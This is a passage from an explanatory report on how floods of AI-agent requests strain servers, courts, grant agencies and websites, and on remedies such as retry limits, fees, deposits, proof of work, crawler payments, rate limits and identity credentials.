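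Giving agents different information shortened their trips. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when everyone received yesterday's travel times and 95 minutes when everyone received the tip and the warning. When five agents received the warning and 15 received the travel times, trips averaged 65 minutes.

A later experiment, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), used computer servers instead of roads. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. Server B could always handle two jobs a round. Server A was down for two rounds and then could handle six, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down. Agents rarely tried A unless they knew it might recover. In one setup, a 69-word description of how A could recover cut GPT-6 Luna's missed deadlines from 61% to 7%.

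The researchers then gave nine agents, all with unfinished jobs and one round left, a record showing that a request to A had succeeded. Seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. If each agent had chosen between A and B at random, with the best possible odds, the group would have completed 7.4 on average. Agents from four of the five model families or versions tested sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini agents favored B and completed 4.9.

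Telling agents how many others were competing did not solve this. Giving each agent a different random number, without saying what to do with it, raised completions from 6.0 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Gemini. When all nine agents got the same number, Sol's completions fell to 5.1, lower than with no numbers, so the benefit came from the differences between agents. Claude Haiku ignored the numbers but spread out when given an explicit rule.

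Both experiments are simple games with two options, and agents couldn't talk to each other. Every agent in the road game was told to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the tip. In the server test, crowding did no harm if the agents had one more round or only six jobs left. Real servers usually allow another try, so the typical result may be delay and extra retries instead of lost work. The same prompts produced different rates of choosing A on different dates, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings.

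### Stopping a loop

A hop limit gives each message a counter that drops by one every time a program passes it on or replies, and the chain ends when the counter reaches zero. Internet packets have long carried such a counter. A hop limit works well when each message triggers one reply, since a limit of ten hops allows at most 11 messages. If each message triggers two, the same limit allows 2,047, so systems also need to cap the number of recipients per message.

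Google recommends a similar method based on time. A request that must finish within 30 seconds carries that deadline with it. If the first program takes seven seconds, the next has 23 left, and every program stops once the time is up. This keeps servers from working on answers nobody is still waiting for.

A budget limits money or tokens. At the pace of the accounting agent's 15,000 calls, a $500 limit would have stopped it in about 36 seconds. But the limit has to actually stop the agent. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, points out that Jenkins's agent had a wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, so the apparent cap never ended the run. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, recommends enforcing a token limit at the gateway between an agent and its model, and capping the number of steps in the agent's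 own code. A budget would probably not have stopped the nine-day conversation, which cost so little that only a time limit or a clear definition of "finished" would have ended it.

tianpan.co proposes at most two or three retries in total across all the layers, so that if one layer retries the others don't. Google suggests a budget for a whole program as well, such as 60 retries a minute, after which further failures are final. With that budget, the 64-fold multiplication can't continue for long, although some requests fail that another attempt might have rescued.

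Back-off makes a program wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. The waits should also be random. If 1,000 programs fail together and all wait exactly one second, the server gets 1,000 requests at once. If each picks a random moment within the next ten seconds, the server gets about 100 requests a second. Random delays spread out retries, as private random numbers spread out the agents choosing a server. The delays don't reduce the number of requests, so back-off can't prevent overload when new requests alone exceed the server's capacity.

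A circuit breaker blocks calls to a service for a while after a set number of failures, then sends a trial request and resumes normal use if it succeeds. Bertram recommends one for each tool an agent uses, so that a single broken tool doesn't use up the whole run. The breaker should let requests through gradually once the service is back because, as the server experiment shows, thousands of agents that resume calls at the same moment may overload it again.

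## Prices, deposits and proof of work

A budget stops a runaway agent because the agent's owner pays the bill. When other people bear the cost, the standard economic remedy is a *Pigouvian charge*, a fee equal to the cost an action imposes on them. People who have to pay this fee act only when the action is worth more to them than it costs everyone, including themselves.

### Setting the charge

The queue formula gives the size of the charge. If each day of delay costs the person waiting $10, the charge at the office that can handle 100 requests a day would be $0.20 when 50 requests arrive a day, $2 when 80 arrive and $38 when 95 arrive. If taxpayers pay for the staff time, the charge should include that cost too.

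But the charge also reduces how many people file. Suppose 95 people a day would file for free, and each dollar of the charge deters one of them. At $38, only 57 would file, and each would cause the others just 31 cents' worth of delay. A charge of about $6.60 would equal the value of the delay each filer causes the others once people have responded to the charge. About 88 people a day would file at that price, 7% fewer than if filing were free, and the average time a request spends in the office would fall from 0.2 days to 0.09.

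A *flat fee* stays the same whatever the load, while a *congestion price* rises and falls with it. A congestion price probably works better for agents than for people, because a program can check the price every few minutes and wait for it to fall. That evens out the load without turning anyone away. But the road and server experiments suggest that thousands of agents running on the same model and watching the same price may all arrive the moment it drops.

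### Refundable deposits

Neither kind of charge depends on whether a request has merit. A *deposit* does, because the receiver returns it if the submission proves valid. The sender gains *b* with probability *p*, pays the cost *c* in any case, and loses the deposit *d* with probability 1 − p. Sending is therefore worthwhile if p × b > c + (1 − p) × d, which rearranges to

p > (c + d) ÷ (b + d)

For a $500 claim that costs $0.50 to file, a $50 deposit raises the lowest chance of success at which filing pays from 0.1% to about 9%. That is close to the 10% that applied when filing took $50 worth of effort. If the receiver spends $30 on each claim, it spends about $330 per success on claims at this threshold, compared with $30,000 without the deposit. The table gives the threshold for claims of three sizes.

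| Value of the claim | No charge | $50 flat fee | $50 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2.5% | Never worth filing | 72% |
| $500 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| $10,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

For the $500 claim, the fee and the deposit deter almost the same people, but strong claimants pay much less under the deposit. Someone with a 90% chance of success expects to lose $5 of the deposit, but would pay the full $50 fee.

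The deposit has to rise with the prize to keep the threshold at 10%. For a $10,000 prize, the largest that curl offered for bug reports, it would be about $1,110. Few honest volunteers would risk that much, which supports Stenberg's view that a refundable fee would be hostile to an open project.

A deposit can restore some of the information that cover letters lost, because a strong applicant is more likely than a weak one to get it back, even if an agent writes both applications. But deposits suit job applications badly, because if 100 equally qualified people compete for 20 jobs, 80 of them lose their deposits through bad luck.

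The receiver could avoid this by refunding everyone who applied in good faith, including those who lose. If *q* is the chance of a refund, the condition becomes p × b > c + (1 − q) × d. An honest claimant who is 95% sure of a refund would then file a $500 claim at any chance of success above 0.6%. A sender who invents a claim and expects no refund would need a chance above 10.1%.

Somebody has to decide whether to refund the deposit on every submission. A court already rules on each case, so this would add little work, but a planning office doesn't rule on individual objections and would have to start. A deposit also doesn't shorten the time it takes to read each report that still arrives, which at curl was 1.5 to 12 hours of the team's time. A receiver that keeps forfeited deposits profits from rejecting submissions, so somebody else should hold the money. Senders will dispute some refused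 refunds, and settling a dispute over a $50 deposit can easily cost more than the deposit.

### Paying with computing time

Charging small amounts of money takes accounts and payment systems, which email never had. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that the sender's computer instead solve a puzzle for each message, as evidence that the sender thought the message worth receiving. Most computers sit idle much of the time, so this would barely affect ordinary people, but a spammer with millions of messages would run out of computing time.

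Their scheme relied on a central authority with a secret key. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a version that needs no authority, which Back invented independently in 1997. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date and a number, and keeps changing the number until the hash begins with the required number of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the average number of attempts, so 20 zeros take about a million. The recipient checks the solution by computing one hash. A solution made for one address is useless at another, and recipients keep a list of accepted solutions so that none can be used twice.

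Back also described an interactive form in which a server sets the puzzle and makes it harder as its load rises. This works like congestion pricing, except that users spend computing time instead of money. He acknowledged that it favors people with fast processors.

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton asked how hard the email puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, and that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run. If advertisers went back to paying 0.1 cents per email, spam would remain profitable until the puzzle limited each machine to about 2,000 emails a day, or 43 seconds of work per email. That limit is 33 times what an average user sends, but spammers would buy fast machines. The best available remedy was a puzzle limited by memory access,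 whose speed varies less between computers than processor speed does. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor had designed one in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (2003). It still ran about four times slower on a weak device than on a workstation, which reduced the margin for ordinary users from 33 times their average sending to 8.

Spammers could also steal computing time. If they hijacked a million machines, the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds per email, limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate mail. That is only about four times the average user's volume, and many people send far more than average. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the two daily limits would have stopped 0.6% and 1.6% of them from sending their normal mail. The equivalent hourly limits would have affected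 5% and 13%, since many people switch their computers on only for a short time.

Later evidence weakens this argument for purchased machines. The Storm campaign that Kanich and colleagues studied earned about $8 per million emails, or 0.0008 cents each. At $1 a day for a computer, one second of computing costs about 0.0012 cents, so even a one-second puzzle would have made the campaign unprofitable on purchased machines. But filters had already cut Storm's income, and a campaign that reached more inboxes could have afforded a harder puzzle. The point about theft still holds, because Storm ran on hijacked machines and its operators didn't pay for the computing.

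### Anubis and the crawlers

Website owners have revived proof of work to deal with AI crawlers. Anubis, a free program by the developer Xe Iaso, makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before it shows the page. Iaso wrote for Tigris Data that Anubis's users include the United Nations.

Solving Anubis's proof-of-work puzzle costs almost nothing because computing is so cheap. Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, calculated the cost of solving it for every site that uses the program. The default puzzle takes about 65,000 attempts, and a solution admits the visitor for a week. Ormandy assumed 11,508 protected sites, one for each user who had starred the project on GitHub. A small free cloud server tries about two million hashes a second and could solve a week's worth of puzzles for all these sites in about six minutes. The cost would stay below a cent a month until several million sites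 used Anubis. Meanwhile, people with slow devices have posted many complaints on the program's forums.

The weekly pass matters as much as the cheap computing. A crawler that copies 100,000 pages from a site solves the same single puzzle as a person who reads one, so the charge per page is close to zero for the visitors who load the site most. Zakaria (2026) makes this objection and adds that the burden falls hardest on people without access to good AI tools. Charging for every page would fix the incentive but make the site unusable, because at $1 a day for a computer, a charge of a tenth of a cent per page takes 86 seconds of computing, longer than any reader would wait.

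Yet Anubis has reduced traffic. In *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, a forum thread about open-access libraries, one participant reports a fall of 60–70% and no complaints from blocked visitors, though people who can't open a page may leave without complaining. According to Scrappey's *What is Anubis firewall*, Anubis blocked most scraping at the code-hosting site Codeberg for several months, but in August 2025 Codeberg reported that many crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles.

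This pattern suggests that Anubis works more as a barrier than as a price. It checks that a program claiming to be a browser behaves like one, and simple crawlers can't run its code. Once their operators have done the engineering to run it, each visit is almost free again. In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, Iaso announced an optional puzzle that takes a lot of memory as well as processing, which should narrow the gap between a phone and a data center. Administrators can reserve it for visitors who look moderately suspicious. Laurie and Clayton expected that any workable scheme would need exemptions like this and warned that the scheme would be complex and fragile.

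### Charging crawlers money

Payments avoid the waste of proof of work, because a site can spend the money on servers, while solving a puzzle only uses electricity. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a charge of this kind with some customers. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes a system in which a site's owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers must pay it. A crawler can ask for the price and accept it within its request. Shahidi and colleagues see Pigouvian logic in this, since crawlers would pay for the costs they impose.

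Site owners can charge only the visitors they can turn away. Cloudflare blocks AI training crawlers by default on sites that have joined since July 2025, and Weiss and colleagues say this gave publishers a stronger position in negotiations. Few sites can do without Googlebot, so Google doesn't face the same pressure.

Cloudflare is already moving away from charging per visit. In *Making AI search smarter*, the company's 2026 account of its plans, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value" because an AI company may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare is therefore experimenting with Pay Per Use. In one trial, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their pages appear in its results.

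Paying for use may be fairer to writers than charging per visit, but it loses the Pigouvian effect of charging crawlers for the load they put on servers. A page that an AI company fetches every hour and never uses would earn nothing, even though it puts more load on the server than a page fetched once and cited thousands of times. Conroy reports that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Even a tiny price per visit should discourage these repeat visits, since the crawler gains nothing from them. Cloudflare plans to deal with them separately, by telling search companies which pages have changed.

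Neither Weiss and colleagues nor Conroy reports how much crawlers have paid. Publishers and AI companies have signed more than 50 licensing agreements since 2023 but negotiated most of them individually, and Weiss and colleagues doubt that the income will replace what publishers have lost.

### x402 and payments by agents

Paying a fraction of a cent by card is impractical. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard online card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which would be about 300 times a payment of a tenth of a cent. x402, a payment protocol that started in May 2025, avoids card fees by using stablecoins, digital tokens that track the dollar. When an agent requests something that costs money, the server replies with a price. The agent signs a transfer, and an intermediary called a facilitator records it on a blockchain and pays the network's fee.

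In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments on the Base network in 280 days up to June 2026, worth $44.1 million. In 21% of the payments, which carried 54% of the value, the payer and the recipient were the same wallet or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets, which could mean deliberate inflation or a wallet company's internal bookkeeping. The remaining 15% may have been real purchases.

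Genuine demand on Base was therefore worth at most $20.3 million. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to services they could name, and the true amount could be anywhere between the two figures. x402's main catalog listed 25,163 paid resources for Base, but these belonged to just 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Facilitators cover the network fees of about a quarter of a cent per payment, so anyone can create millions of payments at almost no cost to themselves. As a result, the system has attracted a flood of nearly free payments, even though it could be used to put a price on nearly free actions.

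Other measurements are broadly consistent with small and uncertain demand. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports about $15 million across 109.6 million payments on all networks by April 2026, after removing activity that looked artificial. That averages 14 cents a payment, although the article describes the average as a fraction of a cent. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that monthly value fell by 77% between November 2025 and May 2026, to $1.19 million. Over 30 days in the summer of 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million payments from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. They interpret this as a market in small, repeated services, but it would be odd for such a market to have five sellers for every buyer, and their method would count people who pay themselves.

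Another obstacle, according to CryptoSlate, is that many wallets ask a person to approve each payment. The attention needed to approve a one-cent purchase is worth more than a cent. If the owner instead gives the agent a budget to spend freely, the price affects only whoever sets the budget or decides how many pages the agent opens. That may be enough to limit requests. At a tenth of a cent a page, an agent that opens 50 pages to compare dishwashers would pay five cents, and its developer would have a reason to make it stop at 20. None of these studies measured whether x402 has reduced the load on any website.

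### Fees for submissions and messages

Academic conferences in AI depend on volunteers to review a rapidly growing number of papers. IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large conference, introduced a charge of $100 per submission, which its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) presents as a way to keep peer review viable. A paper is exempt if none of its authors appears on any other submission. An author's second paper therefore costs $200, because the first one loses its exemption, and each further paper costs $100.

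The rule in IJCAI-ECAI's *Call For Papers And Projects (AI And Social Good)* covers every coauthor, so a student's only paper is subject to the fee if even one coauthor is prolific.

If three reviewers each spent three hours on a paper, a $100 fee would come to about $11 per hour of their time. The fee probably doesn't cover the cost of reviewing a submission, but it may still deter somebody who would otherwise send ten weak papers. The organizers haven't published results that would show whether it does. EMBC, a biomedical engineering conference, charges more for each additional paper. According to its *Registration and submission fees*, one full registration covers two papers, and the third costs $100, the fourth $200 and the fifth $300. This comes closer to charging only people who submit many papers.

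Developer platforms often charge by usage, but only for computing, not for the time people spend reviewing code. Even charges for computing meet resistance. In December 2025 GitHub announced a fee of $0.002 a minute for automatic tests that customers run on their own machines, then postponed it within days after developers objected.

Stock exchanges have longer experience, since trading programs send huge numbers of orders and cancel most of them. In April 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging firms partly by the number of messages they sent. The economists Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that the fee reduced message traffic from trading programs by 30%. But the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 9%, which made trading more expensive for others. Some of the messages had come from firms whose constant updates to their offers helped keep that gap narrow,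 and the fee discouraged those updates along with the other messages.

### Whom a fee keeps out

Fees for public services raise a harder problem, because the people they deter may be poor rather than frivolous. Someone with a 40% chance of winning $500 should be willing to pay $50 to file, but not if they need that $50 for food this week, while a richer person with a 12% chance will pay it.

In July 2013 the British government introduced fees for employment tribunals, which hear disputes over wages and dismissal. A single claimant whose case went to a full hearing paid £390 or £1,200, depending on the type of claim. The number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The share that succeeded also fell, though it should have risen if the fees had mainly stopped weak claims. The UK Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful in 2017, in a case brought by the trade union UNISON. It reasoned that a fee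 can block access to justice even for people who could afford it, if it makes a small claim irrational to pursue.

A tribunal could order an employer who lost to repay the fee, so the fee worked much like a deposit. By the deposit formula, filing a claim for £500 in unpaid wages with a £390 fee made sense only if the chance of success was above 390 ÷ 890, or 44%, before counting any other cost. Many employers who lost also failed to pay what they owed.

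The ruling concerned access to courts, but similar objections apply to fees for any service people use to hold officials to account. Australian politicians, for example, raised them against fees for information requests. Defenders of fees usually propose waivers, refunds or free first use, but each has drawbacks.

A waiver protects people who can't pay, but it also returns them to the 0.1% threshold, where almost any claim is worth filing. In American federal courts, filings have grown fastest among self-represented plaintiffs, 36% of whom have a waiver and so aren't restrained by the $405 filing fee. Applicants also have to prove their poverty, though agents may make that paperwork easier. Claims to Britain's tribunals collapsed even though the tribunals offered waivers.

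Refunds help people with strong cases if they can raise the deposit and wait to get it back. A lower deposit for people on low incomes would make this easier, but would add another check on who qualifies.

If the first use is free, occasional users pay nothing. If a council accepted one objection per person and charged £1 for each further one, the Midlands resident with 500 emails would owe £499, and most objectors would owe nothing. This approach works when a few senders cause most of the load, as on Moltbook, where three accounts posted about 2.2 million times. It would do little in federal court, where about 79% of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged as AI-written came from first-time plaintiffs. It also fails if one person can pose as many different people.

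### Charging for profit

An owner who sets a price may care more about revenue than about congestion. In the example with 95 potential filers, an owner maximizing revenue would charge $47.50 instead of $6.60. Half of the potential filers would then stay away, and the office would be idle more than half the time.

Knight's private road owner behaved better than this only because drivers had an alternative. In the two-road example, drivers will pay no more for the narrow road than the value of the time it saves over the free one. The owner earns the most from a toll worth 20 minutes, which leaves 400 cars on the narrow road. This is also the best outcome for everyone. A trading firm can often move to another exchange, and a crawler can find ordinary facts on another site. But someone objecting to a planning application has no second council to go to, and a publisher with unique articles can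 charge far more than it costs to serve them.

A public regulator could keep such prices from exceeding the cost of congestion, but it would first need to know how many people each price deters. Hardly anyone has measured that for agents, which is one argument for limiting the number of actions directly.

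## Quotas and identity requirements

To set a quota, a receiver needs to know how much it can handle and how to share out that capacity. It doesn't have to guess how many people a price would deter.

### How a rate limit works

Many web services limit each user's requests with a method called the token bucket. (These tokens are unrelated to the units of text that language models process.) The service gives every user an imaginary bucket that holds up to *B* tokens and refills it at *r* tokens a second until it is full. Each request uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses new requests or makes them wait.

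The table follows an agent whose bucket holds ten tokens and gains one a second.

| Time | Tokens available | Requests sent | Accepted | Refused | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 seconds | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 seconds | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The service stores only the number of tokens left and the time of the last request, and calculates the refill when the next request arrives. A user can get at most B + r × t requests through in any *t* seconds, which here is 70 in a minute and 3,610 in an hour. The refill rate therefore limits the long-run load, and the bucket size the largest burst.

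A service can require several tokens for a request that takes a lot of computing. An office that receives letters can't do this as easily, though the word limit on Irish environmental appeals is a rough equivalent.

These limits protect the service only if the number of users is limited too. A thousand users with the bucket in the table could send 10,000 requests at the same moment and another 1,000 every second after that.

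### When a cap beats a price

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares setting a price with capping the quantity when a regulator must decide before knowing how strong demand will be. If demand is higher than expected, the price allows too many actions and the cap allows too few. The better choice depends on which mistake does more harm.

Two slopes determine this. Let *h* be how fast the harm from one more action rises as the number of actions grows, and *b* how fast the value of one more action to senders falls. If both slopes are constant, the advantage of a price over a cap is

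σ² × (b − h) ÷ (2 × b²)

where σ² measures how uncertain demand is. A cap is better when *h* is larger than *b*, meaning that harm rises steeply. Without uncertainty, the two do equally well.

In the earlier example of an office that can handle 100 requests a day, each dollar of the charge deterred one person, so *b* is $1. A day of delay cost the person waiting $10. The harm that one more request does to others rises with each additional arrival, by about one cent at 50 arrivals a day, 22 cents at 80, and $15.60 at 95. This increase equals *b* at about 88 arrivals, so a price works better below that level and a cap works better above it.

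Suppose 85 people a day want to file in a quiet year and 105 in a busy one, and they can't see the queue before they file. In the quiet year, a $6.60 fee and a cap of 88 a day give almost the same result. In the busy year, the fee admits about 98 people a day, and their waiting costs a total of $615 a day. The cap admits 88, and their waiting costs $73 a day. If the 17 people turned away are the ones who valued filing least, the cap leaves people about $420 a day better off than the fee, counting the fee's revenue as a benefit.

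But a cap doesn't identify the people who value filing least. If it turns 17 people away at random, the fee does better by about $330 a day. A first-come, first-served cap may do even worse, because an agent that watches for the opening moment will beat a person who needs the place more. A congestion price that adjusts hourly would also avoid much of the fee's mistake, since Weitzman's comparison applies to limits fixed in advance.

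### Why caps need identity

To give each sender a quota, a receiver has to tell senders apart. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to get around a per-person limit. John Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a well-resourced party can always pass as several, except under unrealistic assumptions.

A per-account limit works like a price. If an account costs *a* to create and allows *k* actions, each action costs an extra a ÷ k. Accounts are often cheap. University of Cambridge researchers who tracked the market for fake accounts reported in December 2025 that passing a text-message check cost about 26 cents on average with an American phone number and almost $5 with a Japanese one. If the council in the Midlands had accepted one objection per phone number, the resident with 500 emails could have bought 500 American numbers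 for about $130.

Limits on internet addresses, like the ones Japan put on comments about its energy plan, have a similar weakness because people can rent addresses. They also affect bystanders, since a whole university or mobile network may share a few addresses.

### Caps on grant applications and papers

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's academic medical research, now accepts at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. The limit includes renewals and resubmissions but excludes training and conference grants. In an August 2025 notice, the agency reported that AI tools had helped principal investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round (NIH, 2025).

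The limit affects few people, since only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). If 13 of 1,000 applicants sent ten each and the rest averaged 1.5, the limit would cut the total from about 1,610 to 1,560, or 3%. If agents later led all 1,000 to apply six times, the total would reach 6,000 without anyone breaking the rule. A cap like this stops one investigator from submitting 40 applications but allows a much larger increase spread across everyone else.

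NIH can't easily handle more applications by reviewing them faster, because it forbids its reviewers to use AI for their critiques. Counting the applications under each name is far easier than enforcing NIH's rule against applications substantially written by AI, because that rule depends on detectors, which disagree widely about formal writing.

A laboratory head could still get around the limit of six applications by asking a junior colleague to lead the seventh. Applications count toward a person's limit only if they list that person as a principal investigator, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026), a university research institute's guide to the rule. NIH also consulted scientists about a separate cap on the number of grants one person may hold. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports that some warned investigators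 could give up the formal role while keeping control of the work. Investigators might also merge projects into fewer, larger applications.

The six-application limit could also hurt some honest applicants. At UC Davis, about two dozen investigators submitted more than six applications in fiscal 2025. The university warns in its guidance that the limit will hurt scientists who rely on NIH money to pay their staff, particularly if NIH funds fewer grants and these scientists need to apply more often.

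arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, chose to restrict types of paper. In October 2025 its computer science section announced that it would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, which language models had made easy to write, and they considered most of them little more than annotated bibliographies. Volunteers run the moderation, so the rule saves them a great deal of reading. But somebody still has to judge the papers, and that work now falls on the journals and conferences, which face floods of their own. In January 2026, arXiv also stopped accepting a university email address alone as sufficient evidence that a new author belongs there. New authors generally need an established one to vouch for them.

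### Court orders against repeat filers

Courts can't cap everyone's lawsuits, but they can restrict individuals. In California, for example, a judge can require people who have lost five suits in seven years while representing themselves to get permission before filing another. Schmitz and colleagues observe that such litigants used to be rare enough for courts to handle individually, partly because filing took a lot of effort, and that agents could make them much more common.

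A Florida appeals court issued such an order on November 18, 2026. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer convicted of fraud, had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. The judges called abusive AI filing "a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice" and ordered the clerk to reject further filings from Jones unless a lawyer in good standing has signed them.

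Jones's seventy filings in 19 months come to fewer than four a month. An average self-represented federal case now produces docket entries at about that rate in its first six months, although those entries include the other side's filings and the judge's orders. A rate limit strict enough to stop Jones could therefore have stopped many ordinary litigants too. The Florida judges could single him out only because they had looked at the content of his filings.

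The order also imposes a particularly strong identity requirement, a lawyer's signature. Lawyers are scarce, charge for their time, and can lose their licenses for signing baseless claims, so requiring a signature brings back most of the cost that AI removed. For the same reason, it could block a valid claim if Jones can't find a lawyer to sign it. Such orders do little about a surge of mostly first-time plaintiffs, who have no record for a judge to act on.

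### What different credentials establish

Receivers need to ask people who aren't under a court order for something easier to get than a lawyer's signature. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make verifying identity much cheaper, which could make new kinds of market rules practical. The available credentials establish quite different things.

| Credential | What the receiver learns | How many one person can get |
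|---|---|---|
| Account, phone number or payment card | Somebody controls that inbox, number or card | Many, usually at a low cost |
| Government ID | The sender's legal identity | Usually one per country |
| Personhood credential | The sender is a person who hasn't used a second identity here | One per issuer |
| World ID | The same, based on an iris scan | One |
| Signed bot | Which company or developer runs the bot | As many as the operator creates |
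| Agent ID linked to a user | Whom the agent is acting for | Any number, all leading to the same user |

#### Accounts and payment cards

An account check usually consists of sending a code to an email address or phone number. Nearly every online service uses one, and it deters casual abuse. It doesn't stop anyone willing to buy accounts, or people who return under a new name, as banned bug reporters did at curl. Payment cards are harder to get in large numbers because a bank has normally checked the owner, but some banks issue customers many virtual card numbers, and requiring a card excludes people without bank accounts.

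#### Government ID

A government ID comes closest to enforcing a limit of one per person, at least within a country. Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the most exposed public services, because an office can then enforce a limit per claimant automatically. The office can also fill in details it already holds, which makes applying easier for people who qualify. Over 100 jurisdictions have some digital identity infrastructure, though its maturity varies widely. European Union law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026.

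Requiring official ID excludes people who have none, roughly 800 million by the World Bank's estimate. It can also end anonymity, which matters to someone who reports corruption or asks a health service an embarrassing question. Companies that collect ID documents can also leak them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

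#### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to limit each person's activity without identifying them. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already received a credential. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer adds a matching public key to its list. When the person visits a website, the phone produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation showing that it holds one of the secrets matching the list without revealing which one. The phone also computes a pseudonym from the secret and the website's name.

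A person's pseudonym stays the same on one website, so the site can count their actions. It differs on every other site, so companies can't combine their records to track that person across sites, even with the issuer's help. A council could use this to accept one objection per resident without learning who objected, though planning law often requires names.

Such credentials are still mostly a proposal, although parts of the technology are in use. Google has added zero-knowledge proofs to its digital wallet so that people can prove their age without showing a birth date. If there are several issuers, a person can collect a credential from each, so a site that accepts ten issuers effectively raises its per-person limit tenfold.

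Holders can also lend or sell their credentials. Suppose a credential allows six claims a year, each worth $5 to a company that files claims in bulk. The company would pay up to $30 a year to use it, and plenty of people would accept that for a credential they never use. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire and asking holders to verify themselves again, which makes renting them out less convenient. But a person who hands a credential to an agent in good faith looks the same to the website as one who rents it out.

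#### World ID

World ID is the largest attempt to issue something like a personhood credential worldwide. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, built the Orb, a device that photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code. If nobody with a matching code has already signed up, the person gets a credential that works much like the one Adler and colleagues describe. The project reported more than 15 million verified people by late 2025, about 0.2% of the world's population, so few services could require the credential without losing most of their users.

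Iris scanning doesn't require identity documents, which helps people who have none. But people can't replace their irises if their iris codes leak, and regulators have objected to the collection. Spain's data protection agency ordered a halt in March 2024, Brazil's banned paying people for scans, and a Kenyan court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there. Paying people to sign up also attracted some who had no use for the credential, and news reports in 2023 described a black market in verified accounts. World has since added a face check that compares the person holding the phone with the person the Orb scanned.

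An iris scan shows that a person exists, but that person may run 50 agents. In March 2026 World released AgentKit, which lets an agent carry proof that a unique person stands behind it. A website can then apply one limit to all 50 agents together. The website would still have to plan for everyone using their full allowance, because most people stayed well below their limits only when every action took their own time, and agents can keep acting without it.

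#### Signed bots

Web Bot Auth identifies software instead of people. A bot normally announces itself with a *user-agent string*, a line of text in each request that any program can copy. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one at a fixed address on its website. The bot signs each request with the other key, and the receiving site checks the signature with the published key. The site can then give a known operator its own token bucket and trust that nobody else is using it.

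OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, and Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud division support the system. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, set up a working group on it in 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a bot that expects a site to block it has an incentive to pose as an ordinary browser. Anyone can create any number of keys, so if a site gives every new signer a generous quota, one operator can multiply its quota by posing as many signers, which is called a Sybil attack. If sites instead accept only signers on a list kept by a large company such as Cloudflare, that company decides which agents can use much of the web.

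#### Agent IDs

A website can't tell from OpenAI's signature which OpenAI user sent the agent. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information such as who is using it and whether it has been involved in incidents. In later work they discuss tying an agent's actions to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. Tying them this way would let a receiver count all of one user's agents together and send complaints to the right person.

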